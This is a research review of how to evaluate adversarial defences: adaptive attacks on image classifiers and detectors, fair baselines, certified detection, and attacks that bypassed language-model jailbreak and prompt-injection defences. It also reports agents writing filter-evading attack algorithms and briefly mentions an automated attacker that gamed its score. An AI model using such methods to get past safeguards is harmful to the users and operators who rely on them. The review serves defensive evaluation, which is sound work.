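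Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed, including those of *The Odds are Odd* and k-Winners-Take-All. Nine of the eleven defences were already known to be broken. The other two were the detector by Yang and colleagues and a training method that Sarkar and colleagues published in 2021, with a reported accuracy under attack of 60.15%. The attack used to evaluate the training method found the planted error for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted error every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 1%.

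Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded on more than three quarters of the images. In the other, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this mistake because its new classifier is always correct before the attack.

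Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, either. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defence.

### Can adaptation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and someone must always tune them to the defence.

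A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated much of that tuning in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that experts mostly assemble attacks from familiar components. An expert chooses a search method and its settings, decides what to maximise, and replaces or removes any step in the defence that spoils the gradient. Their tool tries combinations of these choices on a small sample of images, keeps the most promising and retests them on larger samples. It then searches for a second attack that works on the images on which the first attack failed, and repeats the process.

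On 10 of 24 defences, the automated search tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The difference was largest for a detector that Stutz and colleagues published in 2020. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 77.6%, the developers' own adaptive attacks to 31.6%, and the tool to 26.9%. On the other 14 defences, the tool was about as strong as AutoAttack and usually faster.

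The tool was less successful where an expert had found an unusual idea. Against one of the thirteen defences from 2020, the handmade attack had cut accuracy to 0%, while the tool cut it to 3.1%. The results also depended on the time limit. In one test of k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, the tool left an accuracy of 63.6% under its normal limit, but only 17.7% when each attack could run for 30 seconds per image. Yao and colleagues say that their set of components is bound to be incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

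AI agents can now devise some adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce images that defeat a defence, given its paper and code. The benchmark has 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version, a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 13%, although the two did about equally well on the simplified ones. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better.

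The agents in *Claudini* (2026) write general attack algorithms for language models. They start with more than 30 published algorithms, propose a new one, run it, study the score and try again, normally without human help. In one experiment, the agents worked directly against an OpenAI model that filters harmful content, with full access to its weights. Their best algorithm got 80% of 40 new harmful requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing one. In another, one of their algorithms succeeded every time against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had developed that algorithm on unrelated models, so it succeeded because it was a better general search, not because it was adapted to the defence.

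Most of the agents' gains came from recombining and tuning known methods, much as in Yao and colleagues' search, and this was enough to beat all the human-designed algorithms in the comparison. The agents did far worse without the library of earlier attacks. The claim that adaptation cannot be automated is therefore no longer true in general, at least when the attacker has the model and a program can score each attempt. People still had to choose the threat model and define success, and an error in either would carry over into every attack the agents wrote.

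*Claudini* proposes agent-run attacks as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. This is a sensible minimum because such attacks are repeatable and save expert time. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness, since the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed against defences that people had already broken. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well. They considered the adaptive testing of language-model defences in 2025 worse than that of image defences a decade earlier.

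### When can a developer stop?

Developers can reasonably complain that these demands have no end. However many attacks a developer runs, a reviewer can always ask for another.

A failed attack can be good evidence that a defence is robust, though testing can't prove it. If the developer reports which attacks they ran, for how long and with what knowledge, the result rules out those attacks at that level of effort. The report also gives critics something specific to check. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a critic can reject by pointing to a faulty line without disproving the theorem. In the same way, a critic should be able to reject an evaluation because its attack misses planted errors, even if nobody has broken the defence yet. Answering that criticism is a finite task, because the developer can fix the attack and run it again.

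Good documentation includes working code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code from only 46 to run.

Some defences do survive repeated attempts to break them. When Yao and colleagues ran their tool on five of the best adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy under attack was between 57% and 63%, less than a tenth of a percentage point from AutoAttack's figure for each classifier. The tool found only variations of one existing attack for these classifiers, so a new kind of attack might lower accuracy further. But adversarial training has now withstood years of attempts, which is much better evidence than any developer's own test.

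### Certified detection

A proof can replace the search for attacks if it covers every input the threat model allows. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers such a proof for detectors of altered images. The proof relies on the Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes.

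To change the label, an attacker has to wipe out the lead of the correct label and put another label ahead. If the total change to the image is at most *ε*, the scores can move only so far, and therefore:

*lead on the original image + lead on the altered image ≤ √2 × L × ε*

A lead is never negative, so the lead on the altered image can't exceed √2 × *L* × *ε*. A detector that rejects every image with a lead at or below this value catches every successful attack within the limit, whatever method the attacker used.

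For example, a network with *L* = 1 and a limit of *ε* = 0.5 has a threshold of about 0.71. If the correct label leads by 2 on the original image, no permitted change can alter the label. If it leads by 0.3, an attacker may be able to change the label, but the new label can lead by at most 0.41, so the detector will reject the image. However, the detector also rejects every unaltered image with a lead of 0.71 or less.

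The guarantee is complete only if *L* is known. Some networks have a built-in limit, and Zhang and colleagues certifiably detected all attacks within the limit on one of these. But such networks are less accurate on ordinary images. For a standard network, the limits researchers can prove are usually so high that the detector would reject almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate *L* separately around each image, and the proof holds only where the estimate is high enough.

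On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors rejected every tested adversarial example within the limit, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of them. The remaining rejections are ordinary test results, so an adaptive attacker might look for images that the proof doesn't cover. An operator also can't tell whether the proof covers a new image, because checking would require the original, unaltered image.

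The detectors can raise many false alarms. With *ε* = 0.5, one rejected 93.6% of unaltered photographs. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. For a larger ImageNet classifier and a limit of 0.1, the false alarm rate was 3.6%. An operator who wants protection against larger changes has to accept more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who exceeds the stated limit.

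## Comparing a new defence with earlier models

A robustness figure means little unless the developer also reports the dataset, the limit on the attacker and the scores of other defences. In *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, an accuracy under attack of 62% would be at or near the top of the ImageNet table but about 25th in the CIFAR-10 table. The tables also use different limits on the attacker, who may change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels on ImageNet and by up to 8 on CIFAR-10.

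### What has to be equal

Two filters should be compared at the same false positive rate on the same harmless inputs, because any filter can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs. Suppose an old filter catches 80% of attacks with 1% false positives, and a new one catches 85% with 3%. If the developer lowers the old filter's threshold until it also has 3% false positives, it might catch 88%, more than the new filter.

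Compute matters as much. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table lists one training method from 2021 with four sizes of network. The smallest has an accuracy under attack of 56.7%, and the others have 60.7%, 64.2% and 64.6%. A developer could add a useless idea to the largest network, compare it with the smallest, and report a gain of about eight percentage points. Training data can have an even larger effect. A method from 2024 scored 57.1% with the standard training images and 67.7% with 20 million artificial images added, although the second network was slightly shallower.

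Some defences use the extra compute later, when they receive an input, for example to clean up each image or adjust the network to it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) cites a 2022 evaluation of such defences by Croce and colleagues. Under adaptive attack, none did better than ordinary robust classifiers, and all needed more compute to run.

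For filters on language models, the protected model has to be the same, because some models comply with far more of the attacks that get through. With invented numbers:

| | Attacks the filter misses | Missed attacks the model complies with | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A on a cautious model | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Filter B on a compliant model | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Filter A on the compliant model | 20% | 60% | 12% |

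On the same model, filter A lets through twice as many successful attacks as filter B, but a developer going by the first two rows would choose A.

The threat model also has to match, including how it measures the size of a change. *VanillaBench* lists a defence called MeanSparse with a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 87.3% when the limit is on the attacker's total change to the image, and 75.3% when it applies to each pixel value separately. The second network was larger, so its lower score comes from the harder threat model. Several developers in the CIFAR-10 table used a limit of 7.9 brightness levels instead of 8, a smaller difference that is easier to miss and makes their task very slightly easier.

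Equal attack effort is the hardest condition to meet. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computing time by testing defences on a quarter of the test images and cutting the attack from 100 steps to 40. A comparison within the study can still be fair if every defence faces the same shortened attack, but these scores are not comparable with those from a full test.

Running the same attack on two defences doesn't guarantee that both are tested equally hard, because researchers may have tuned the attack to the older one. They need to spend time adapting it to the newer defence before the two scores are comparable.

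### Which baselines to include

A new defence needs at least three baselines: the undefended model, the best earlier defence and a simple alternative.

Testing the undefended model shows whether the attack works at all. In the CIFAR-10 table, an ordinary classifier labels 94.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and none under attack, so any accuracy a defended model has under attack must come from its defence. For a language model, the same test shows how often the model refuses attacks without a defence. If it already refuses 95% of the test attacks, adding a filter that does nothing will give an attack success rate of 5%.

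Comparison with the undefended model also shows how much the defence reduces ordinary accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Niklas Bunzel found that papers on robust classifiers rarely report this, and he gives three reasons. Researchers in the field compare their models with earlier robust ones. They often use network designs other than those that lead the rankings of ordinary classifiers, which makes a direct comparison awkward. Many also train on extra data, so it isn't clear whether the ordinary model should have that data too.

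The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model a developer uses for comparison. The 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist limited changes to each pixel value were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. The gap was 7.6 points against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, and 7.9 points when Bunzel counted only exact matches. Choosing an ordinary model from the same year made almost no difference, because ordinary accuracy on this dataset had already reached 99.5% by 2020. The 12-point gap is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier, since it could use the best ordinary model instead. A researcher who wants to know how much accuracy is lost to robust training itself needs the figure for exact matches.

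A new defence has to be compared with the best earlier one available, and the settings chosen by the earlier defence's developers may need adjusting for the new test. If a team spends months tuning its own filter but runs the old one with its default threshold, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning.

A simple alternative is anything an operator could do with much less effort, such as using the old filter with a stricter threshold, having a general-purpose language model label each prompt, or enlarging the old defence until it uses as much compute as the new one. When the new defence is an add-on, the obvious alternative is to leave it out. This comparison matters because an add-on can reduce robustness, as k-Winners-Take-All did when combined with adversarial training in the earlier case.

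### The RobustBench records

Comparing every new image defence with all the earlier ones would take each research team a lot of work. Croce and colleagues instead test every classifier with AutoAttack and publish the results in one table. Since AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every classifier, they admit only those on which it should work well. A classifier must have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while processing an image. They argue that defences which break these rules often just mask their gradients.

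They also publish the results of adaptive attacks that other researchers send in, and RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against them. The CIFAR-10 record for changes of up to 8 brightness levels has risen slowly:

| Year of the classifier | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

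The 2024 leader is a very large, adversarially trained network whose developers added 300 million artificial images to its training data. It labels 93.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 kinds of object, the RobustBench record for accuracy under attack is 42.7%, set in 2023.

The records may understate recent progress. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest classifier in the ranking in July 2026 dated from 2024, so either nobody has beaten the leaders or few people submit new models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, three points above the record, but its classifier is randomised, so the ranking's rules exclude it. The paper says that the earlier randomised defences in its comparison differ in design, compute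 and attack. It tests its own defence with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. That may be enough for this defence, but Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 random variations per step against k-Winners-Take-All, so the result needs an adaptive attack by someone else before it counts as a record.

Add-ons show most clearly how a standard attack can mislead a comparison. The two in the table below are MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a network's internal values, and a component that uses differential equations to keep those values stable. Their developers added them to classifiers that RobustBench had already ranked:

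| Add-on and original classifier | Original alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 CIFAR-10 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 CIFAR-10 classifier | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Differential equations on a 2021 CIFAR-10 classifier | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

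Every row shows a gain under AutoAttack and a loss under the adaptive attack. Two of the losses are under one percentage point, so the safest conclusion is that these add-ons gave no extra robustness. The adaptive attacks were quite simple. For MeanSparse, the attackers used a smooth approximation of one of the add-on's steps when they calculated gradients. For the differential equations, they built attacks on the original classifier and transferred them to the defended model.

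The attack used for a ranking can therefore determine which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack alone and lists a MeanSparse model as the most robust in each of its four categories. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables, which take the adaptive results into account, MeanSparse ranks second, behind the classifiers it was meant to improve.

AutoAttack, the standard attack, seems to work well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. In 94 of the 98 entries for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack is within half a percentage point of the lowest known accuracy under attack, though some of that agreement may only mean that nobody has tried another attack. The four exceptions are the three CIFAR-10 add-ons above and k-Winners-Take-All, so developers who add an unusual component to a network have the most reason to distrust a standard score.

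### How reused attacks favour the new filter

Developers of filters for language models have no ranking like this. They often compare a new filter with an old one on attacks saved from earlier tests, so the result depends on which attacks they kept.

Suppose that red-teamers wrote 1,000 attacks on a system with an old filter. The filter caught 900, and the developer kept only the 100 it missed, because those seemed the most interesting. Now the developer runs a new filter on the 100, and it catches 60. Nobody tests it on the other 900, but if someone did, it would catch 700:

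| | Old filter catches | New filter catches |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 attacks that the developer kept | 0 (0%) | 60 (60%) |
| The 900 that the developer threw away | 900 (100%) | 700 (78%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 760 (76%) |

The new filter seems far better than the old one on the attacks the developer kept, but it misses 240 of the full 1,000, while the old one misses 100.

The developer chose the 100 attacks because the old filter had missed them, so the old filter was bound to score zero. Almost any replacement would beat it. A program that flagged one prompt in twenty at random would catch about five of the attacks.

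The 60 catches do matter when deciding whether to run the two filters together. The pair would catch 960 of the 1,000 attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each filter flags 1% of harmless requests, the pair flags between 1% and 2%.

Keeping all 1,000 attacks removes this bias but may leave another. Red-teamers usually see whether an attempt worked and revise it if it didn't, so their attacks gradually come to fit the weaknesses of the system they are attacking. A new filter has different weaknesses, which nobody has looked for yet. The 2025 study of low-compute jailbreak detectors had this problem, as did Anthropic when it scored later versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on prompts from an earlier red-teaming programme.

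The remedy is to give attackers the same time and information against each filter, then run every attack on both. The results might look like this:

| | Old filter stops | New filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks made against the old filter | 10% | 70% |
| Attacks made against the new filter | 65% | 5% |

A real attacker adapts to whichever filter is in use, so the fair comparison is between 10% and 5%, and the new filter is slightly worse. A developer who had only the first row would think the new filter was seven times better.

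### Old attacks on new models

Reused attacks can quickly show that a new defence isn't good enough, although they can't prove that it is better. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

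They then tried a jailbreak that someone had written for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media. Without any changes, it succeeded on 100% of the requests to the new model. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

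Comparing the two DeepSeek models on direct requests would not have revealed this weakness. Rerunning published attacks on each new model takes little time, and a single success shows that a known vulnerability remains. The check is especially worthwhile before a developer releases a model's weights, because they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, points out another drawback of comparing a model only with its predecessor. Such a comparison may show that a developer's safeguards have improved, but not how they compare with those of other developers. FAR.AI therefore attacked four leading models under the same conditions, using a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. The aim was to find universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests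 in a field such as biology or hacking.

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that an attacker with its toolkit could break Grok 4.5 in every field for $58, but would have to spend more than $14,000 on either of the two strongest models.

A gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of attacks alone. Still, the toolkit recombines techniques that developers can study in advance, and the cost estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. Against some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Ranking the two strongest models against each other would require attackers who adapted to each.

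### Turning a detector into a classifier

Developers of a robust image classifier can compare it with adversarial training, which has survived years of attacks. Detectors of altered images lack a similar baseline because researchers have broken so many of them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows how to compare detectors with robust classifiers instead.

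Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, claiming that a detector is 90% robust when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels is equivalent to claiming that a classifier is 90% accurate against changes of up to 4 levels. Other researchers would examine the classifier claim very carefully, because the best known figure in 2022, without extra training data, was about 79%. The detector claim sounds less surprising because detection seems easier than classification.

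In the proof, a detector is a system that gives each input a label or rejects it. Let *e* be the largest change the attacker may make, and take an unaltered input *x* with the correct label *y*. The detector fails on *x* if either of these is true:

- It rejects *x* itself or gives it the wrong label.
- Somewhere within distance *e* of *x* there is an input that it accepts with a wrong label.

The robust risk with detection is the share of unaltered inputs on which the detector fails. The first condition matters because a detector that rejected everything would otherwise have a perfect score. In symbols, with *x′* for an altered input and fail equal to 1 or 0:

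*risk with detection at e = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ within e of x of fail(x, x′) ]*

An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs. Its robust risk at a given distance is the share of unaltered inputs with at least one wrongly labelled input within that distance.

Tramèr builds a classifier from the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, give the detector's label.
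2. If the detector rejects it, search every input within distance *e*/2 for one that the detector accepts, and give that label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

The theorem states that this classifier resists changes half as large at least as well as the detector resists the full change:

*classifier's robust risk at e/2 ≤ detector's robust risk with detection at e*

To prove it, take any unaltered input *x* on which the detector does not fail, and let an attacker move it by at most *e*/2, to *x′*. There are two cases.

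If the detector accepts *x′*, the classifier copies the detector's label, which must be correct because *x′* is within *e* of *x* and the detector gives no wrong labels there.

If the detector rejects *x′*, the classifier searches within *e*/2 of *x′* for an input that the detector accepts. Such an input always exists, because the detector accepts *x*, which is within *e*/2 of *x′*. If the search finds a different accepted input, *z*, then *z* is at most *e* from *x*, because *z* and *x* are each at most *e*/2 from *x′*. The detector's label for *z* must therefore be correct too.

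The classifier is therefore correct wherever the attacker moves *x*. It can fail only on inputs where the detector also fails, which proves the inequality. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, because it copies every label the detector gives.

### The construction on a line

Suppose a one-dimensional example has only two unaltered inputs, the number 0, labelled "left", and the number 10, labelled "right". The detector labels numbers up to 1 "left" and numbers from 9 up "right", and rejects those in between.

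Let *e* be 8. An attacker who starts at 0 can get as far as 8. In that range, the detector either labels an input "left" or rejects it, so it never gives a wrong label. It also never gives a wrong label when an attacker starts at 10 and moves down to 2. The detector's robust risk with detection at distance 8 is therefore zero.

The new classifier should then resist every change of up to 4:

| Input received | Numbers within 4 | Accepted by the detector | Classifier's label |
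|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No search needed | 0.5 itself | Left |
| 4, moved from 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | Left |
| 6, moved from 10 | 2 to 10 | 9 to 10 | Right |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | 1 and 9 | Either |

The last row does no harm because an attacker with a limit of 4 cannot reach 5 from either starting point. The distance has to shrink because an attacker with a limit of 8 could reach 5 from both. A detector can reject 5, but a classifier has to choose a label, which will be wrong for one of the two starting points.

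Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since two flips can't turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by taking the majority.

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that resists changes of *e*/2, Tramèr builds a detector for changes of *e* by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within *e*/2. On the line, a classifier that divides the numbers at 5 gives a detector that rejects everything between 1 and 9, the same detector as in the example. However, the new detector may reject an unaltered input on which the classifier is correct but not robust.

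### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of their developers hadn't reported the robust risk with detection, so he calculated an upper limit from the figures they had reported:

*risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate*

A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a false positive rate of 20% on CIFAR-10, a miss rate of at most 19% under their own adaptive attack, and an ordinary error rate of 5%. These rates add up to a risk of at most 44%, so the robust accuracy is at least 56% for a total change of up to 4. The theorem then implies that a classifier could reach 56% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

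The sum may count some images twice, so the developers' results could imply even more than this. The same check doesn't work for a detector with only a published AUROC, because an AUROC doesn't give the false positive rate and miss rate at a single threshold.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. Nine exceeded the best classifier by more than ten percentage points in at least one test. One detector, by Miller and colleagues, implied 75% where the best classifier had 30%. For the other three, the gap was between two and seven points, which is too small to prove much. The two that passed the check were the noise-based detector in *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, and one by Jha and colleagues. These are five of the results:

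| Detector | Images | Robust accuracy implied at *e*/2 | Best classifier at *e*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | At least 98% | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | At least 30% | 55% |

None of the 12 papers mentioned that its detector would amount to a breakthrough in classification. Most of the developers tested only fixed attacks and concluded that their detectors would resist all attacks. Tramèr's calculation quantifies what that conclusion would require. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but it was probably too weak. In their test on MNIST digits, the permitted change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker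 could turn one digit into another, so the detector can't have been as robust as the test suggested.

Passing the check is not evidence that a defence is robust. *The Odds are Odd* passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate from 71.4% to zero. The check flags implausibly good results, so a useless detector with modest published results can pass.

The check should also use current records. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench is 73.7% accurate for changes of up to 8 brightness levels. A new CIFAR-10 detector with more than 73.7% robust accuracy for changes of up to 16 levels would therefore imply a new record for classifiers, and its developers should be able to explain how they achieved that accuracy.

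Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and a certified detector from 2021 had 37% for changes of up to 8. With those limits doubled to 8 and 16 levels, the guaranteed accuracies were 33% and 32%. These are only two pairs of results, but they agree with the idea that a detector can handle changes about twice as large as a classifier can.

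### Where the theorem stops

Nobody could run Tramèr's classifier on real images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and with a limit of 4 brightness levels in each direction, each has up to nine options. The classifier would have to search about 10^2,931 images. A clever search might need far fewer, but no known method always finds an accepted image for a neural network in a reasonable time.

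A good detector would therefore prove only that a good but impossibly slow classifier exists. Even that would be surprising, unless unlimited computing time makes robust classification easy. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether it does, but argues that the evidence suggests otherwise. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, and the difficulty is matching that on new images. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious of a detector that seems this good, but the argument can't replace an attack that breaks it.

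The objection is stronger for certified defences. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every permitted change, so a slow classifier with a much better guarantee would not be a breakthrough.

The proof also requires a true measure of distance, in which going from *x* to *z* by way of *x′* is never shorter than going directly. The size of an adversarial patch doesn't meet this condition. Suppose an attacker can replace one square block of a 32 × 32 pixel image. Changing a 5 × 5 block in one corner and then a 5 × 5 block in the opposite corner takes two patches of 25 pixels each. A single square patch that covers both changes would have to cover the whole image, or 1,024 pixels. The step in the proof that adds two distances of *e*/2 therefore fails.

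Prompts are more difficult. A developer could define a distance between two prompts, such as the number of words that differ, but an attacker can write any prompt they like, however far it is from a harmless one. Gluch and Goldwasser point out that Tramèr's result doesn't apply to attackers who may submit arbitrary inputs. They prove a related equivalence for classification without any limit on distance. They show that a developer can efficiently turn a defence that has to detect bad inputs into one that may either detect them or answer them correctly, and vice versa.

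Gluch and Goldwasser's proof relies on each input having one correct answer. The new detector flags an attack when the original and defended models give different answers, because one of them must then be wrong. Two good chatbots will nearly always word their answers differently, so the same detector would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser also construct a text-generating task in which a defender can answer attacks correctly but cannot detect them, if certain cryptographic methods are secure.

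*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a stronger result for filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it constructs language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both results rule out a general proof that an efficient prompt filter exists for every language model. They concern specially constructed cases, so they don't show that filters must fail on the chatbots people use. But they leave developers of prompt filters without a theoretical way to compare them like Tramèr's, so comparing two such filters requires attacking both.

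## How defences for language models fared when attackers adapted

Comparing two prompt filters requires attacking both, but attacks on text have been much less reliable than the standard attacks on images. A failed attack on a text defence is therefore even weaker evidence that the defence works.

### Why text is harder to test than images

Gradients are less useful for attacking text than images, because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly lighter or darker, so they can calculate which small change helps, make it and repeat. Replacing a single word can change a model's behaviour unpredictably, so gradients give only a rough idea of which replacement will help, and the attacker has to try a great many. GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, queries the model about 256,000 times to choose 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable, and used one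 on only one of the twelve defences they tested.

Image tests limit the size of the change so that the picture stays recognisable and its correct label stays the same. Such a limit makes little sense for prompts, because one extra word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Instead, threat models for text usually restrict which part of the input the attacker controls. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's own testing, lets the attacker write anything in one email or calendar entry.

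Attackers also have trouble telling whether an attack is making progress. An image classifier gives every label a score, so an attacker can see whether the wrong label's score is rising. A prompt injection often succeeds only if the model takes one exact action, such as sending a user's passport number to the attacker, and Shi and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge had difficulty ranking the failed attempts. An automated attack may therefore fail even against a weak defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, reports that an automated attack on its own model failed in this way. The paper doesn't count that failure as evidence of robustness, and claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

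Skilled people have often done better than programs at attacking language models. In image research, the best attacks were nearly always programs, since nobody can find the right pixel changes by hand. Nasr and colleagues compare attacks on text to ordinary computer security, where people find most new attacks with some help from software. Many developers still test their defences only with old prompts or a brief run of a general-purpose attack.

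### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their results in October 2025. Three of the twelve defences change the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four are stand-alone detectors. The other two rely on the attacker not knowing a secret.

The researchers used four methods of attack: a gradient-based attack, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model is trained against the defence), an automated search that keeps revising its most promising attempts, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because one automated attacker had learned to raise its score without succeeding.

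| Defence | What it does | Attack success in earlier tests | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
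| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Up to 4% | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside material stops a model from repeating a secret word | Near zero | Bypassed in every case |

The earlier figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel are the developers' own. Nasr and colleagues measured the earlier figures for the first two defences with the attack built into AgentDojo. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier figure for StruQ. Two defences against jailbreaks did no better than these five. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers.

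One of the remaining defences, MELON, gives a direct measure of what knowledge of a defence adds. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the outside material. With MELON protecting Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the results were:

| Attacker | Attack success |
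|---|---|
| Uses AgentDojo's built-in attack | 23% |
| Searches with feedback, without knowing how MELON works | 76% |
| Searches with feedback and full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

Feedback and repeated attempts added 53 percentage points to the attack success rate, and knowledge added another 19. Those 19 points were about four fifths of the cases where attacks had still failed. This result comes from one defence on one model, so the split between feedback and knowledge could be quite different elsewhere.

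### The four stand-alone detectors

Three of the detectors, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and the developers of PIGuard, are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested all four on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with these results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Detector | Users' tasks completed | Success of the built-in attack | Success of the adaptive search |
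|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

A single input could fool both the model and its detector, as with the image detectors Carlini and Wagner tested. Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a detector could catch them only by flagging ordinary text much more often.

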